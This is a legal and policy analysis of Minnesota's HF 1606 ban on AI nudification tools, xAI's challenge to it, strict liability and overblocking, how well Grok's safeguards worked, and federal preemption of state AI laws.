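Read literally, HF 1606 even lets a user who asked for an unlawful image of herself sue the company for making it, because anyone depicted in such an image can sue. She would have trouble proving any damages, but the attorney general can seek a penalty without them. The company would therefore have to rely mainly on the attorney general deciding not to seek one.

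The state's lawyers wrote that xAI wrongly "assumes that the Nudification Ban bars something it does not". They explained that consenting adults can photograph themselves, which leads to "the same" result. That leaves open whether the law covers the edited picture. A camera also cannot always give the same result. Someone considering breast reconstruction, for example, might want to see how she could look afterwards, which she cannot photograph before the surgery. A simple AI preview made from a clothed photograph could violate HF 1606. xAI says the law should have exempted medical images, among others.

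The woman would not violate the TAKE IT DOWN Act, both because she consented and because the act expressly exempts people who publish such forgeries of themselves. This is the clearest case in which HF 1606 goes too far, and neither the realism test nor a narrow definition of "intimate part" would fix that.

### A fake nude of a classmate that nobody shares

If a boy uses an AI tool to make a realistic nude of a 15-year-old girl in his class and keeps it on his phone, HF 1606 makes the tool's owner liable, but not the boy.

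The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not apply, because he has not published anything. Whether he has broken another federal law depends on the picture. If it shows her in a sexual act, or exhibits her genitals lasciviously, it could be child sexual abuse material, and possessing it could be a crime. If it shows only her bare breasts, the federal definition probably does not cover it. Threatening to post it unless she sends him real pictures could violate the TAKE IT DOWN Act even though nobody else has seen the image, provided the act counts the image as intimate.

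The law covers less when both people are adult college students. Making and keeping a nudified image usually breaks no federal law unless the image is obscene, and Minnesota's deepfake crime applies only if someone disseminates it.

Minnesota's criminal law gives some support to the state's argument that Grok Imagine disseminates an image by delivering it to the user, because the law defines dissemination to include distribution to one person other than the subject. But if delivering a fake to one user is dissemination, Minnesota's earlier deepfake laws might apply to some companies that do it knowingly, which would make it harder for the state to argue that those laws came too late to help. The criminal law also protects online services from liability solely for content that someone else provides.

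The state's argument is stronger when it claims only that HF 1606 prevents images the other laws do not cover. The department's claim that federal law addresses the same conduct is partly right for the 15-year-old and mostly wrong for the college student.

### An obvious cartoon

Minnesota is right that HF 1606 does not cover an AI-generated nude caricature of a celebrity with a giant head and flat colors. No reasonable person would believe the cartoon body belongs to the celebrity, so the image fails the law's realism test. xAI objects that the law has no exceptions for artistic or political value, but this image does not need one. The first Senate draft was less clear because it covered any alteration of an image that revealed an intimate part, realistic or not.

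The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not cover the caricature either, because nobody could mistake it for an authentic image. But a cartoon can violate federal law if it is obscene and depicts the sexual abuse of a child. HF 1606 would not apply to that cartoon, so federal law is broader than Minnesota's in this case.

Most arguments about realism will concern pictures between a cartoon and a photograph, such as a lifelike face on an oddly smooth body, or a convincing nude with six fingers on one hand. Minnesota's focus on the body part may help victims, since a badly drawn hand does not show that the rest of the body is fake. Under the federal test, a defendant could argue that, because of the hand, nobody would mistake the whole picture for a real one.

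### A fake made by hand

Because of the exemption for tools that require skill, Photoshop's maker would not be liable if someone used the program to make a convincing nude of a neighbor, even if the image were identical to one Grok Imagine could produce in seconds.

If the user posted the picture, federal law would treat it much like an AI-made one. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers forgeries made with software or "any other computer-generated or technological means". Minnesota's deepfake crime could also apply. Unlike HF 1606, these laws on publication depend very little on how the image was made.

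The state's lawyers, who point satirists to this exemption, wrote that a picture made in Photoshop "could more easily be identified as fake". That is a weak reason for treating it differently, because a skilled editor can make a very realistic picture, and HF 1606 would not cover an obvious fake whatever tool produced it. The stronger defense of the exemption is that far fewer people will harass a neighbor if doing so takes an evening of skilled work.

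The exemption may also be hard to apply to modern photo editors, some of which have AI features that fill in part of a picture from a written request. Davis and Pampuch, the House research analysts, summarized the exemption as requiring a human creator "directing and controlling the output". The tool also has to *require* skill. An AI company might argue that its users direct the output by writing long prompts and refining the results, but that argument fails if a beginner can get the same picture with one sentence. For the same reason, calling a program a photo editor would not protect its maker if the program had a one-click feature that undressed people.

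### How the legislature could narrow the law

Two civil-liberties groups, the ACLU of Minnesota and FIRE, had concerns about the law's reach, but Klasfeld did not describe their objections in detail.

The simplest way to reduce that reach would be to make lack of consent part of the violation, so that the state or a victim would have to show that the person in the picture had not agreed. This would remove the company's liability for pictures with no victim, such as the woman's edit of her own photograph and the surgery preview. It need not weaken protection for victims, because a company would still be liable if a user lied about having permission. Companies that could not check consent would have good reason to keep the function off, so some lawful users might still be unable to get the pictures they wanted.

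Consent would not solve the problem of satire, since politicians rarely agree to be mocked. The legislature could borrow the public-interest exemption from its deepfake laws, but software usually can't determine whether a user plans to publish a political joke or harass someone. The state's civil deepfake law offers a more workable condition, protecting material of public interest only if the person sharing it clearly identifies it as a deepfake. A tool could add a visible label automatically, and HF 1606 could exempt labeled pictures of public officials that show no more of the body than swimwear would. People could crop out the label, which is a reason not to extend the exemption to nudes.

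Dunn also suggested that the legislature focus on distribution. That would bring HF 1606 closest to federal law, but it would remove most of what the Minnesota law adds.

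## Liability without fault and the limits of safeguards

Dunn's other suggestion to Frank, a safe harbor for platforms that act in good faith, would change when a company is liable but not which images are prohibited. As written, HF 1606 appears to make a company liable every time a user succeeds in making a covered image, regardless of the company's rules or safeguards. xAI objects that this treats it the same as a platform that deliberately allows such images, The Next Web reported.

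### How strict liability works in HF 1606

To win against a company under HF 1606, the state has to prove that the company owned or controlled the tool, that a user nudified an image with it, and that the result meets the law's definition. This is strict liability, so the state does not have to prove what the company knew or how good its filters were. A company whose filters stopped 9,999 attempts and missed one would still be liable for the one they missed.

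There are respectable reasons for strict liability. A woman whose picture has been nudified cannot easily find out how xAI's filters worked that day, and strict liability spares her from having to. It also gives the company a reason to keep improving its filters after they meet the industry's standard. Courts have long held manufacturers liable for some defective products without proof of carelessness. When the complaint is about a product's design, though, they usually ask whether a safer design was reasonably available, which HF 1606 does not require them to do.

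Only the word "allow" might soften the rule. The Minnesota House of Representatives' *New law bans access to nudification technology* quotes the main prohibition: an owner "must not allow a user" to nudify an image with the service. In ordinary speech, a shopkeeper who locks up at night does not allow a burglary, even if one happens. A judge could read the word that way, which would give a company with serious filters a defense.

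But the state has not offered that reading. xAI complained to Frank about a "strict-liability regime with no scienter requirement" (scienter is the legal term for guilty knowledge). In its reply, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office did not deny that the law works this way, and it defended the result.

A narrow reading of "allow" might not help xAI much. The same sentence of the law also forbids an owner to nudify an image "on behalf of a user", and "allow" does not apply to that part. Grok Imagine makes the picture itself when a user asks for one, so the state could argue that xAI does the nudifying. The narrow reading would probably be more useful to the maker of a program that people run on their own computers.

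### The penalty arithmetic

The maximum civil penalty is $500,000 for each unlawful use. If a court treated every image that got past a company's filters as one use, the most it could impose would grow like this:

| Images | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| 10 | $5 million |
| 1,000 | $500 million |
| 100,000 | $50 billion |

The amount in the middle row roughly equals what SpaceX has set aside for xAI's pending lawsuits. Even a very good filter could let through that row's 1,000 images if users made 10 million attempts and the filter missed one in 10,000.

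These are maximums, and a court need not impose them. According to the official summary by Davis and Pampuch, a company that violates the law "would be liable" to an injured person for damages but only "may be subject to" a civil penalty. Engadget's *xAI is challenging a new Minnesota law banning 'nudify' apps* wrongly reported that the law would fine developers $500,000 every time. xAI could also invoke the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines, which the Supreme Court applied to the states in *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019). A $50 billion penalty against a company that had blocked nearly every attempt would be an obvious candidate for such a challenge.

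Counting violations by image is also only approximate, because the law sets the penalty for each unlawful "access, download, or use". One request that returns four pictures might be a single use. Downloading an app and then nudifying one photograph with it might be two violations.

The maximum penalty still matters to a company, because it has to decide what to block without knowing whether a future attorney general will ask for $500 or $500,000.

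### *Smith v. California* and the pressure to overblock

In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court reversed a bookseller's conviction under a Los Angeles ordinance that made it a crime to keep an obscene book in a shop, even if the seller didn't know what was in it. The Court reasoned that a seller who could be jailed over a book he hadn't read would stock only the books he had inspected. Since nobody can read every book in a shop, customers would lose lawful books along with the obscene ones. The justices accepted that a state can hold a grocer responsible for bad food without proof of fault, but they said the First Amendment bars the same rule for booksellers.

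A company deciding which image requests to refuse faces the same pressure. Suppose it earns five cents per request, so that refusing a lawful one loses it almost nothing, and expects to pay the full $500,000 for each unlawful image. It then loses money, on average, by fulfilling any request with more than a one-in-10-million chance of producing an unlawful image. If it expects to pay only $500, the cutoff is one in 10,000, which would still rule out a lot of innocent beach photographs.

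The ordinance in *Smith* was criminal and HF 1606 is civil, but that difference may not help Minnesota much. The Court relied on *Smith* in 1964 when it limited libel damages against newspapers, and it observed that the fear of damages can inhibit speech more than the fear of prosecution. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), it held that states may not make publishers liable without fault, even for false and damaging statements about private people.

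The state's main reply is that xAI isn't in the bookseller's position. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office wrote that the company "knows how to identify and quantify illegal uses" and cannot play "the proverbial ostrich". This argument has some force, because software can examine every request and picture, while no bookseller could examine every book. But the fact that a company can count the abuse it has caught doesn't show that it could catch the rest. The state's brief also quotes a warning to SpaceX investors that the company "may not have insight into, or control over" what other people do with its AI. Companies write such warnings broadly, but this one describes the problem fairly well.

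The state has a stronger argument when it says that xAI can switch the feature off, because the company then doesn't need to detect anything. How much lawful material would be lost depends on what xAI switches off. The xAI employee's declaration describes an "image-editing feature", while the state's lawyers call the same thing "nudification technology". Switching off all image editing would also stop people from restoring family photographs, which Minnesota does not want to prevent.

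The lack of a knowledge requirement may also be xAI's best answer to *Moody*. xAI's facial challenge is difficult because Minnesota can plainly ban some of these images, above all sexual images of real children. But in *New York v. Ferber* (1982), which put child sexual abuse material outside the First Amendment, the Court wrote that criminal liability for it still requires some element of scienter. Minnesota's lawyers cite *Ferber* for the First Amendment exclusion but not for the scienter requirement. No court has yet said that the requirement extends to civil penalties as heavy as these. If it does, HF 1606 has the same defect whatever the image shows, and xAI would have much less need to count lawful and unlawful images.

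### What xAI's enforcement figures show

xAI says it enforces its rules, citing the 50,000 accounts it suspended in 2026, its 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and the 244 arrests it contributed to. By the time it sued, the reports came to roughly 340 a day. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office says "something is wrong" if a company has to make that many.

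The figures alone support neither conclusion. More reports could mean that more people abused the tool or that xAI got better at detecting abuse. A report may concern an attempt that the filters blocked, so 70,000 reports do not mean that Grok made 70,000 unlawful images. Federal law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it, so the reports are weak evidence of unusual diligence.

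Knowing the share of attempts that succeeded would help show how well xAI's safeguards worked. They were working well if all 70,000 reports came from blocked attempts, but if the reports all came from finished images, the safeguards mostly recorded harm instead of preventing it.

The reports and arrests also provide very little information about the hardest part of the case, which is fake nudes of adults that nobody has published. The center deals with the exploitation of children, and existing law already covers many of those images. HF 1606 adds the most protection for adults whose fake nudes remain unpublished.

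There was about one arrest for every 290 reports, which supports Assistant Attorney General Kimble's argument at the hearing that consequences come only after the fact. Some users live abroad and investigations take time, so the ratio will probably improve. But a user who made such an image in early 2026 had little reason to expect an arrest by July.

xAI's lawsuits against users may deter people who have something to lose. In one, Engadget reported, it accused a South Carolina user of making intimate images from real photographs of numerous adults and minors. But suing is a slow and expensive way to deal with tens of thousands of accounts.

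### How well Grok's safeguards worked

xAI promised in January 2026 to block undressed images wherever they were illegal, and said it had taken "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from making such edits to pictures of real people for any user, according to Star Tribune's *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images*. It said it had limited the image tools to paying subscribers so that it could hold people accountable for abusing the account.

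The payment requirement was sensible because it addressed the state's complaint that nobody can identify most of the people who make these images. But it does not seem to have lasted or to have covered every version of the tool. In August the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, citing xAI's own complaint, wrote that Grok Imagine "requires no money, no skill, no specialized software".

The independent evidence on the other measures is mixed. AI Forensics found that revealing images made up a much smaller share of Grok's output by mid-January, but the group measured what Grok posted, not how often it refused. Fewer people may have been asking for such images by then, and some had lost access because they did not pay. xAI announced its technical measures at about the time of the mid-January count, so those measures can't explain the whole drop.

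Engadget reported that Grok still let users undress people after xAI had put its measures in place. That shows that the safeguards sometimes failed, but not how often. According to MPR News, xAI has told the appeals court that Grok Imagine has "rigorous protections" against nudified images of real people. Both statements can be true, because a filter that stops 99% of attempts is rigorous by most standards but still lets through 10,000 images if people try a million times.

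A useful test would start with photographs of adults who had agreed to take part. Testers would make a fixed number of requests, some prohibited and some innocent, and record how many prohibited images the tool produced and how many innocent requests it refused. They would repeat the test after each update, because a new model may behave differently. A court could use the first count to judge how much harm remains and the second to judge how much lawful speech the safeguards block. Both are needed to resolve the dispute over HF 1606, but so far the parties have argued mostly from totals.

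### What xAI changed for Minnesota users

According to *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026), xAI says it disabled the nudification capability for users in Minnesota, added Minnesota-only restrictions to Grok Imagine, and increased its moderation of image-editing requests from the state by more than 10%.

This is awkward for xAI because its rules already forbade nudifying real people, and it had said in January that it was blocking edits that put them in revealing clothing. If it could disable the capability in August, some of it must have remained until then. xAI could answer that HF 1606 covers more than its own rules do, so it had to block additional requests that it considers lawful. That is plausible because the law defines an intimate part broadly.

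The 10% figure could help settle the point, but it is hard to interpret by itself. If Grok had been refusing 100 of every 1,000 edits, a 10% increase would mean 110 refusals, while an increase of ten percentage points would mean 200. Either way, the figure doesn't show how many of the extra refusals were for lawful pictures. xAI presumably has the records, and a sample of them would be the first direct evidence of the overblocking it complains about.

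The changes also give some support to the state's claim about a switch, because they suggest that xAI could restrict one kind of edit without removing the whole editor. Ticong instead concludes from them that state laws can split one national product into local versions before any court has decided whether those laws are valid.

Restricting users by location may also leave xAI open to lawsuits. HF 1606 lets a victim sue in Minnesota if she lives there, so xAI might still be sued if a user in Wisconsin nudified her photograph. Under that reading, xAI would have to change the tool everywhere to avoid liability.

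Other companies seem to have been less cautious. FOX 9's *Musk vs. Minnesota on nudification law* reported that some apps were still making explicit AI images after the ban took effect. A $500,000 penalty will lead a company that employs lawyers and expects to be sued to change its product, but an anonymous operator may ignore it.

### Removing images after the fact

The Justice Department and xAI both point to federal law, including its 48-hour removal rule, as a milder alternative. A removal rule avoids most of the *Smith* problem because the platform knows about the image from a report, and nobody has to block a request in advance.

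Platforms had to comply with the removal rule from 19 May 2026, about ten weeks before xAI sued. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office argues that xAI's enforcement figures prove that the existing laws do not work, but the figures can't prove that about the removal rule. They start in January, before the duty began, and mostly concern misuse of a tool, while the rule covers images that somebody has already posted.

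To judge whether the removal rule works, a court would want to know how many requests people made, how often platforms met the deadline, how often copies reappeared, and how many lawful images platforms also removed. The state's brief has none of these figures, and neither do the passages reporters quoted from the Justice Department's statement. The department relied on the rule as evidence that federal law already addresses the harm, but neither side has shown whether removal works.

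The rule's limits are clearer, because they follow from how it works. It works only if someone posts the image on a covered platform, the person in it finds it and reports it, and the platform removes it and then finds the copies. If each of those five steps succeeded four times in five, the process would work for only about a third of images. The rule can't reach an image that its maker keeps on a phone. RAINN told legislators that images spread so quickly once posted that they become "nearly impossible to remove".

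Speed is another difficulty. According to RAINN's testimony, Grok produced 190 sexualized images a minute in January. At that rate, it would make about 547,000 more in the 48 hours a platform has to deal with one report, although many of those may not show real people.

A removal rule is still useful because it is the only one of these rules that helps a woman whose picture is already online, even if a user made the picture with a program no regulator can reach. It complements a rule for the tools that make these images, but it is a poor substitute for one if the aim is to stop people from making them.

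### Three ways to hold a company liable

A legislature can regulate the tool without making companies strictly liable in every case. It could hold them liable only for knowing or careless conduct, or keep strict liability but add a safe harbor for companies whose precautions have passed a test.

| Rule | What a general-purpose tool would have to do | What a service built for nudification would have to do |
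|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Switch off any feature that might produce a covered image, or pay for each miss | Close, or stop serving the state |
| Liability for knowing or careless conduct | Take reasonable care, and fix the failures it learns about | Close, since its purpose proves its knowledge |
| Safe harbor for tested precautions | Pass regular tests and keep passing them | Close, since passing would mean giving up its product |

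Strict liability adds little against the services that do the most to promote nudification, where the main obstacle is finding the owners. RAINN's testimony describes apps that advertise on mainstream social media with slogans such as "Undress Any Girl You Want", and prosecutors could easily prove what the owners of such apps intended. In its brief, Minnesota compares nudification tools to drug paraphernalia and cites a case about a law on objects "designed or intended for use" with drugs. A similar test would cover these apps but not a general image editor.

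Other states have targeted nudification services without copying Minnesota's rule. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* notes that Texas and California have passed laws aimed at the services' operators. A 2025 Texas law forbids developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful deepfakes. Because that standard is so strict, the law would almost never apply to a general tool like Grok.

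For general tools, the effect of a knowledge rule depends on what the company has to know. xAI knows that some users try to nudify people. If that is enough for liability, the rule is close to strict liability. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a case about terrorist groups on social media, the Supreme Court held that a general awareness of misuse did not make platforms liable for aiding it. If the company instead has to know about a particular image, it will usually find out too late, which is also the weakness of the removal rule.

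Carelessness is a better test because it depends on what the company did about a risk it knew of. xAI might well lose under it. A jury could ask why the image tool stayed available in January once the scale of the abuse was obvious, and the 70,000 reports would be evidence that the company understood the danger later in the year. But the victim has to prove what happened inside the company, which takes money and years. A legislature could ease that burden by making the company prove it took reasonable care.

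A safe harbor would give companies more certainty, if it rewards results. Dunn's version, for platforms that act in good faith, is too vague, and a company might claim it based on its terms of service. A stricter version would require independent tests like those described above, a maximum failure rate, and quick repairs. The Texas law has a limited version, a defense for companies that discover a violation through their own testing.

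Such a test would have gaps. Testers can't lawfully try to make sexual images of real children, so they would have to use images of adults to infer how well the tool protects children. A company might also improve its filters only until they passed. And a tool that failed once in 10,000 attempts would still leave 500 victims after five million attempts, and none of them would have a claim if the safe harbor were complete.

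The legislature could reduce that last problem by treating penalties and compensation differently, since HF 1606 already separates the attorney general's claim from the victim's. A company that passed the tests could be protected from the $500,000 penalties and punitive damages but still have to pay a victim for her actual losses. That would remove most of the pressure to refuse innocent requests. Because of *Gertz*, the state would probably still have to let the company defeat her claim by proving it had taken reasonable care.

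## Federal AI policy and the power of states

Minnesota can choose among those rules only while federal law leaves the choice to the states. The Trump administration wants to take away much of that choice, and this policy is the source of the Justice Department's second claim against HF 1606, that heavy state rules could slow AI development. In the passages reporters quoted, the department's lawyers supported the claim by citing the president's orders. Those orders explain the department's interest in the case, but they aren't evidence for the claim or a reason for a judge to set the law aside.

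### What the December 2025 order does

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), complains that state AI laws differ from one another, that some force companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulate conduct in other states. The order adopts a policy of "minimally burdensome" national rules and assigns work to several officials:

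- The attorney general must set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the policy.
- The commerce secretary must publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and must make the listed states ineligible for part of the remaining money in a federal broadband program.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
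- The FTC must explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".
- Two White House advisers must draft a bill for Congress that preempts conflicting state laws.

Most of this has little to do with HF 1606. The Minnesota law requires no disclosure, and the fake nudes it covers are not truthful outputs. The commerce secretary's list was due by 11 March 2026, eight weeks before Governor Walz signed the law, so a list published on time could not have included it. The order singles out only one state law, Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems.

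In a one-page memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the attorney general told Justice Department staff that the task force would challenge state laws that unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, are preempted by existing federal regulations, or are otherwise unlawful. Minnesota's law is easy to describe as more than minimally burdensome because it carries $500,000 penalties, but that only makes it a possible target. To win in court, the department would need to show that the law is unlawful for some other reason.

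The broadband money lets the administration pressure a state without going to court. If the commerce secretary later listed HF 1606, Minnesota could lose funds, although the order applies the condition only as far as federal law allows. Trump also told agencies to consider making other grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce its AI law. Such a promise could stop Attorney General Ellison from seeking penalties, but it would not repeal HF 1606, which also lets victims sue on their own.

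### Whether the order exempts child-safety laws

The order has a narrow exemption for child safety. Under section 8, the bill that the White House advisers draft must not propose preempting "otherwise lawful" state AI laws on child safety, data centers, or a state's own use of AI. The restriction applies only to that draft. Nothing in the order or the attorney general's memo stops the task force from challenging a child-safety law. The department therefore did not break the president's instructions by criticizing HF 1606, though the law is of a kind that he had partly agreed to leave to the states.

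It is less clear whether HF 1606 counts as a child-safety law. It protects people of every age, and the women whose testimony did most to get it passed were adults. A broad exemption for laws "relating to" child safety might cover all of it, while a narrower one might preserve it only for images of minors. Jessica Guistolise and the other women would then have no claim under the law if the same thing happened to them again.

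Even under the narrower exemption, a company that faced liability only for images of minors would have good reason to refuse requests involving anyone who looked young, because software can't reliably tell from a photograph whether someone is 17 or 19.

The words "otherwise lawful" also matter. If HF 1606 violates the First Amendment, as xAI argues, an exemption from preemption will not rescue it.

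### What could displace a state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties priority over conflicting state law. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can have the force of law only if Congress or the Constitution has given the president the power to issue it.

The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). An international court had ruled that the United States violated the rights of Mexican citizens on death row, and President George W. Bush issued a memorandum directing state courts to comply. Texas refused, and the Court ruled in its favor. Bush could rely on a treaty and an international judgment, while Trump's order on AI cites only his general authority under "the Constitution and the laws". The order also calls for legislation, which would be unnecessary if the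 president could bind the states by order alone.

An act of Congress would be the clearest way to displace HF 1606. Congress can set national rules for AI tools and state that they replace state rules, but it has to do this by regulating private parties or giving them rights. The Supreme Court held in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a case about a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting, that Congress may not tell state legislatures which laws they can pass. A bill that gave AI companies a right to offer a product free of certain state restrictions would probably meet this requirement, but one that only told states not to legislate might not.

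A federal law can also displace a state law without mentioning it if a company cannot obey both or if the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. xAI can obey both HF 1606 and the TAKE IT DOWN Act by keeping the nudification function off and removing reported images within 48 hours. xAI's better argument would be that Congress deliberately limited the federal crime to knowing conduct, and that a state rule without that limit interferes with Congress's choice.

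The Supreme Court has ruled both ways on whether federal product safety regulation blocks lawsuits under state law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court blocked a lawsuit over a car without an airbag because federal regulators had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of safety devices. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), it let a patient sue over a drug's warning label that federal regulators had approved, because Congress had not meant that approval to rule out stronger state protection. HF 1606 looks closer to *Wyeth*, because the TAKE IT DOWN Act restricts publication and nothing in it gives companies a choice about whether to let people make the images.

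Section 230, which shields online services from liability for what others post, is the existing federal statute most likely to limit Minnesota's ban, because it expressly overrides inconsistent state laws. A website that only hosts a nudified picture could invoke it. Grok Imagine generates the picture itself, so xAI would have to argue that only the user who typed the request provided the picture. AI Challenge Watch lists no Section 230 claim in xAI's Minnesota lawsuit.

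The Constitution may also limit state AI laws even if Congress has not acted. xAI relies on free speech, but the administration's complaint about 50 different regimes fits better with the Commerce Clause. That clause gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts also read it as a limit on state laws that discriminate against or unduly burden that trade. HF 1606 treats a Minnesota company the same as a Californian one. But it lets a Minnesotan sue over an image that somebody in Wisconsin made, which could pressure a company to change its product outside Minnesota.

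That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all affected farms were in other states. In that case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the justices rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid if it changes how businesses operate elsewhere. They left some room to challenge laws that clearly place an excessive burden on trade, but a company would need evidence of that burden.

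### Efforts in Congress to preempt state AI laws

Congress has considered preempting state AI laws several times since 2025 but has not yet done so. House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws into the 2025 budget bill. Republican Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz negotiated a five-year version that exempted laws on children's online safety and child sexual abuse material unless they placed an undue burden on AI. Blackburn then abandoned the deal over concerns about children, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

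The dispute over that exemption is relevant to Minnesota because the exemption might not have shielded HF 1606 from challenge. If the law had been in force, its supporters could have cited the exemption for child sexual abuse material, but xAI could have replied that liability for every missed image was an undue burden, which the exemption did not cover.

That November, Republican leaders again proposed language to preempt enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). That attempt also failed, and Trump signed his order within weeks. In March 2026, the White House followed with a National AI Legislative Framework, which the law firm Barnes & Thornburg connects with the Justice Department's intervention in Colorado.

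On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the next major proposal, a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would also write existing federal AI programs into law.

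The proposed federal AI bill's effect on HF 1606 would depend on how Congress defines the state laws it preempts. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes them as laws "related to AI development". HF 1606 regulates what a finished service lets people do, not how a company trains or tests a model, so Minnesota would have a good argument that the law covers use rather than development. xAI could answer that a company has to build its safeguards into the product, so a rule about use soon becomes a rule about development. Congress should make clear in the definition which result it wants instead of leaving the question to a judge.

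By September, Senate negotiators were working on a broader bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, which drew on reporting by Reuters. A duty of care generally requires a company to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. If the final duty covered fake nudes and let victims sue, it could replace Minnesota's strict liability with something close to liability for carelessness, which many free-speech critics would prefer. If the duty covered only catastrophic risks but the bill still overrode state AI laws on every subject, people in Minnesota would lose HF 1606 without getting comparable protection.

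By then, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote the industry, Bullis (2026) noted in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but no quick path to a law. The November midterm elections did not immediately change that. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects differing state laws to continue but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. As of early December, Congress had not broadly preempted state AI laws, so the national standard that the Justice Department invoked against Minnesota was still a proposal.

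### The Colorado intervention

The department went much further in Colorado. In 2024, the state had passed SB 24-205, a law on AI systems that help make decisions such as who gets a mortgage, a college place or a job. Companies that developed or used these systems would have had to make disclosures and take steps to prevent discrimination, including unintentional discrimination. The law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026.

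xAI sued on 9 April. Its claims included free speech, equal protection and the Commerce Clause, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. Fifteen days later, the department moved to join as a party. According to the Justice Department, the law violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection in two ways. It required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups, which the department argued would push them to treat people differently by race and sex. It also exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

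The law firm Proskauer wrote that the filing appeared to be the government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since Trump's order. Jenner & Block pointed out that the department did not bring a claim about interstate commerce, even though the order lists that ground first in its instructions to the task force. Two officials defended the filing publicly, one by attacking "woke DEI ideology" and the other by talking about the AI race. The department's legal claim was much closer to the first official's argument than to the second's.

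No judge ruled on the merits of the Colorado case. On 27 April, a magistrate judge granted a joint request to pause enforcement, according to the legal news site LawFuel. The order gave xAI 28 days to file a new injunction request or an amended complaint after the state issued final regulations or replaced the law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The legislature replaced the law, by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law, SB 26-189, on 14 May, less than three weeks after the Justice Department stepped in.

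Colorado's narrower replacement law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers and focuses on transparency, documentation and consumers' rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. Legislators dropped the bias audits and the diversity provision that the department had challenged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that supports state regulation, said the change might leave the court with little or nothing to decide.

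The administration got most of what it wanted in Colorado, though not solely because of its own actions. Polis had been urging legislators to revise the law for two years, and business and consumer groups had been negotiating for about as long. The lawsuit and the intervention probably sped up the revision.

| | Colorado | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the state law | Discrimination by AI systems | Nudified images |
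| Department's role | Moved to become a party | Filed a statement of interest |
| Department's constitutional claim | Equal protection | None reported |
| What it asked for | An end to the law | No particular ruling |

xAI's differing legal claims in Colorado and Minnesota explain much of the difference in the department's role. A provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the attorney general intervene in federal lawsuits that allege a denial of equal protection because of race, sex or certain other characteristics. xAI made an equal-protection claim in Colorado but not in Minnesota. No similar statute lets the federal government join an ordinary free-speech lawsuit, and the government would have had trouble arguing that HF 1606 violated its own right to speak. It could have claimed preemption in its own name, but that claim would have been weak without a federal statute that clearly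 conflicts with HF 1606.

Politics probably mattered as well. Trump's order had attacked Colorado's law before the department intervened, whereas asking to block Minnesota's law would have looked like defending fake nudes. Colorado's retreat also depended on a governor who wanted to change the law, and Minnesota's leaders have shown no similar wish.

### Evidence on the cost of different state rules

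Trump's order treats it as true "by definition" that differing rules are costly, and cites no study. Fifty sets of rules are harder to follow than one, all else being equal, but that doesn't show how much harder, or whether the cost is large enough to slow AI development.

Most arguments about a patchwork of state laws don't separate the cost of obeying a rule at all from the extra cost of obeying different versions of it. If a filter costs $1 million to build and another $50,000 to adapt to each state's rules, serving all 50 states costs $3.5 million, including $2.5 million for the adaptations. Only the $2.5 million supports preemption, because a company would still have to spend the original $1 million under a single national rule. That first million is an argument against regulating the tool at all. Either amount is small for xAI, though $2.5 million could ruin a start-up.

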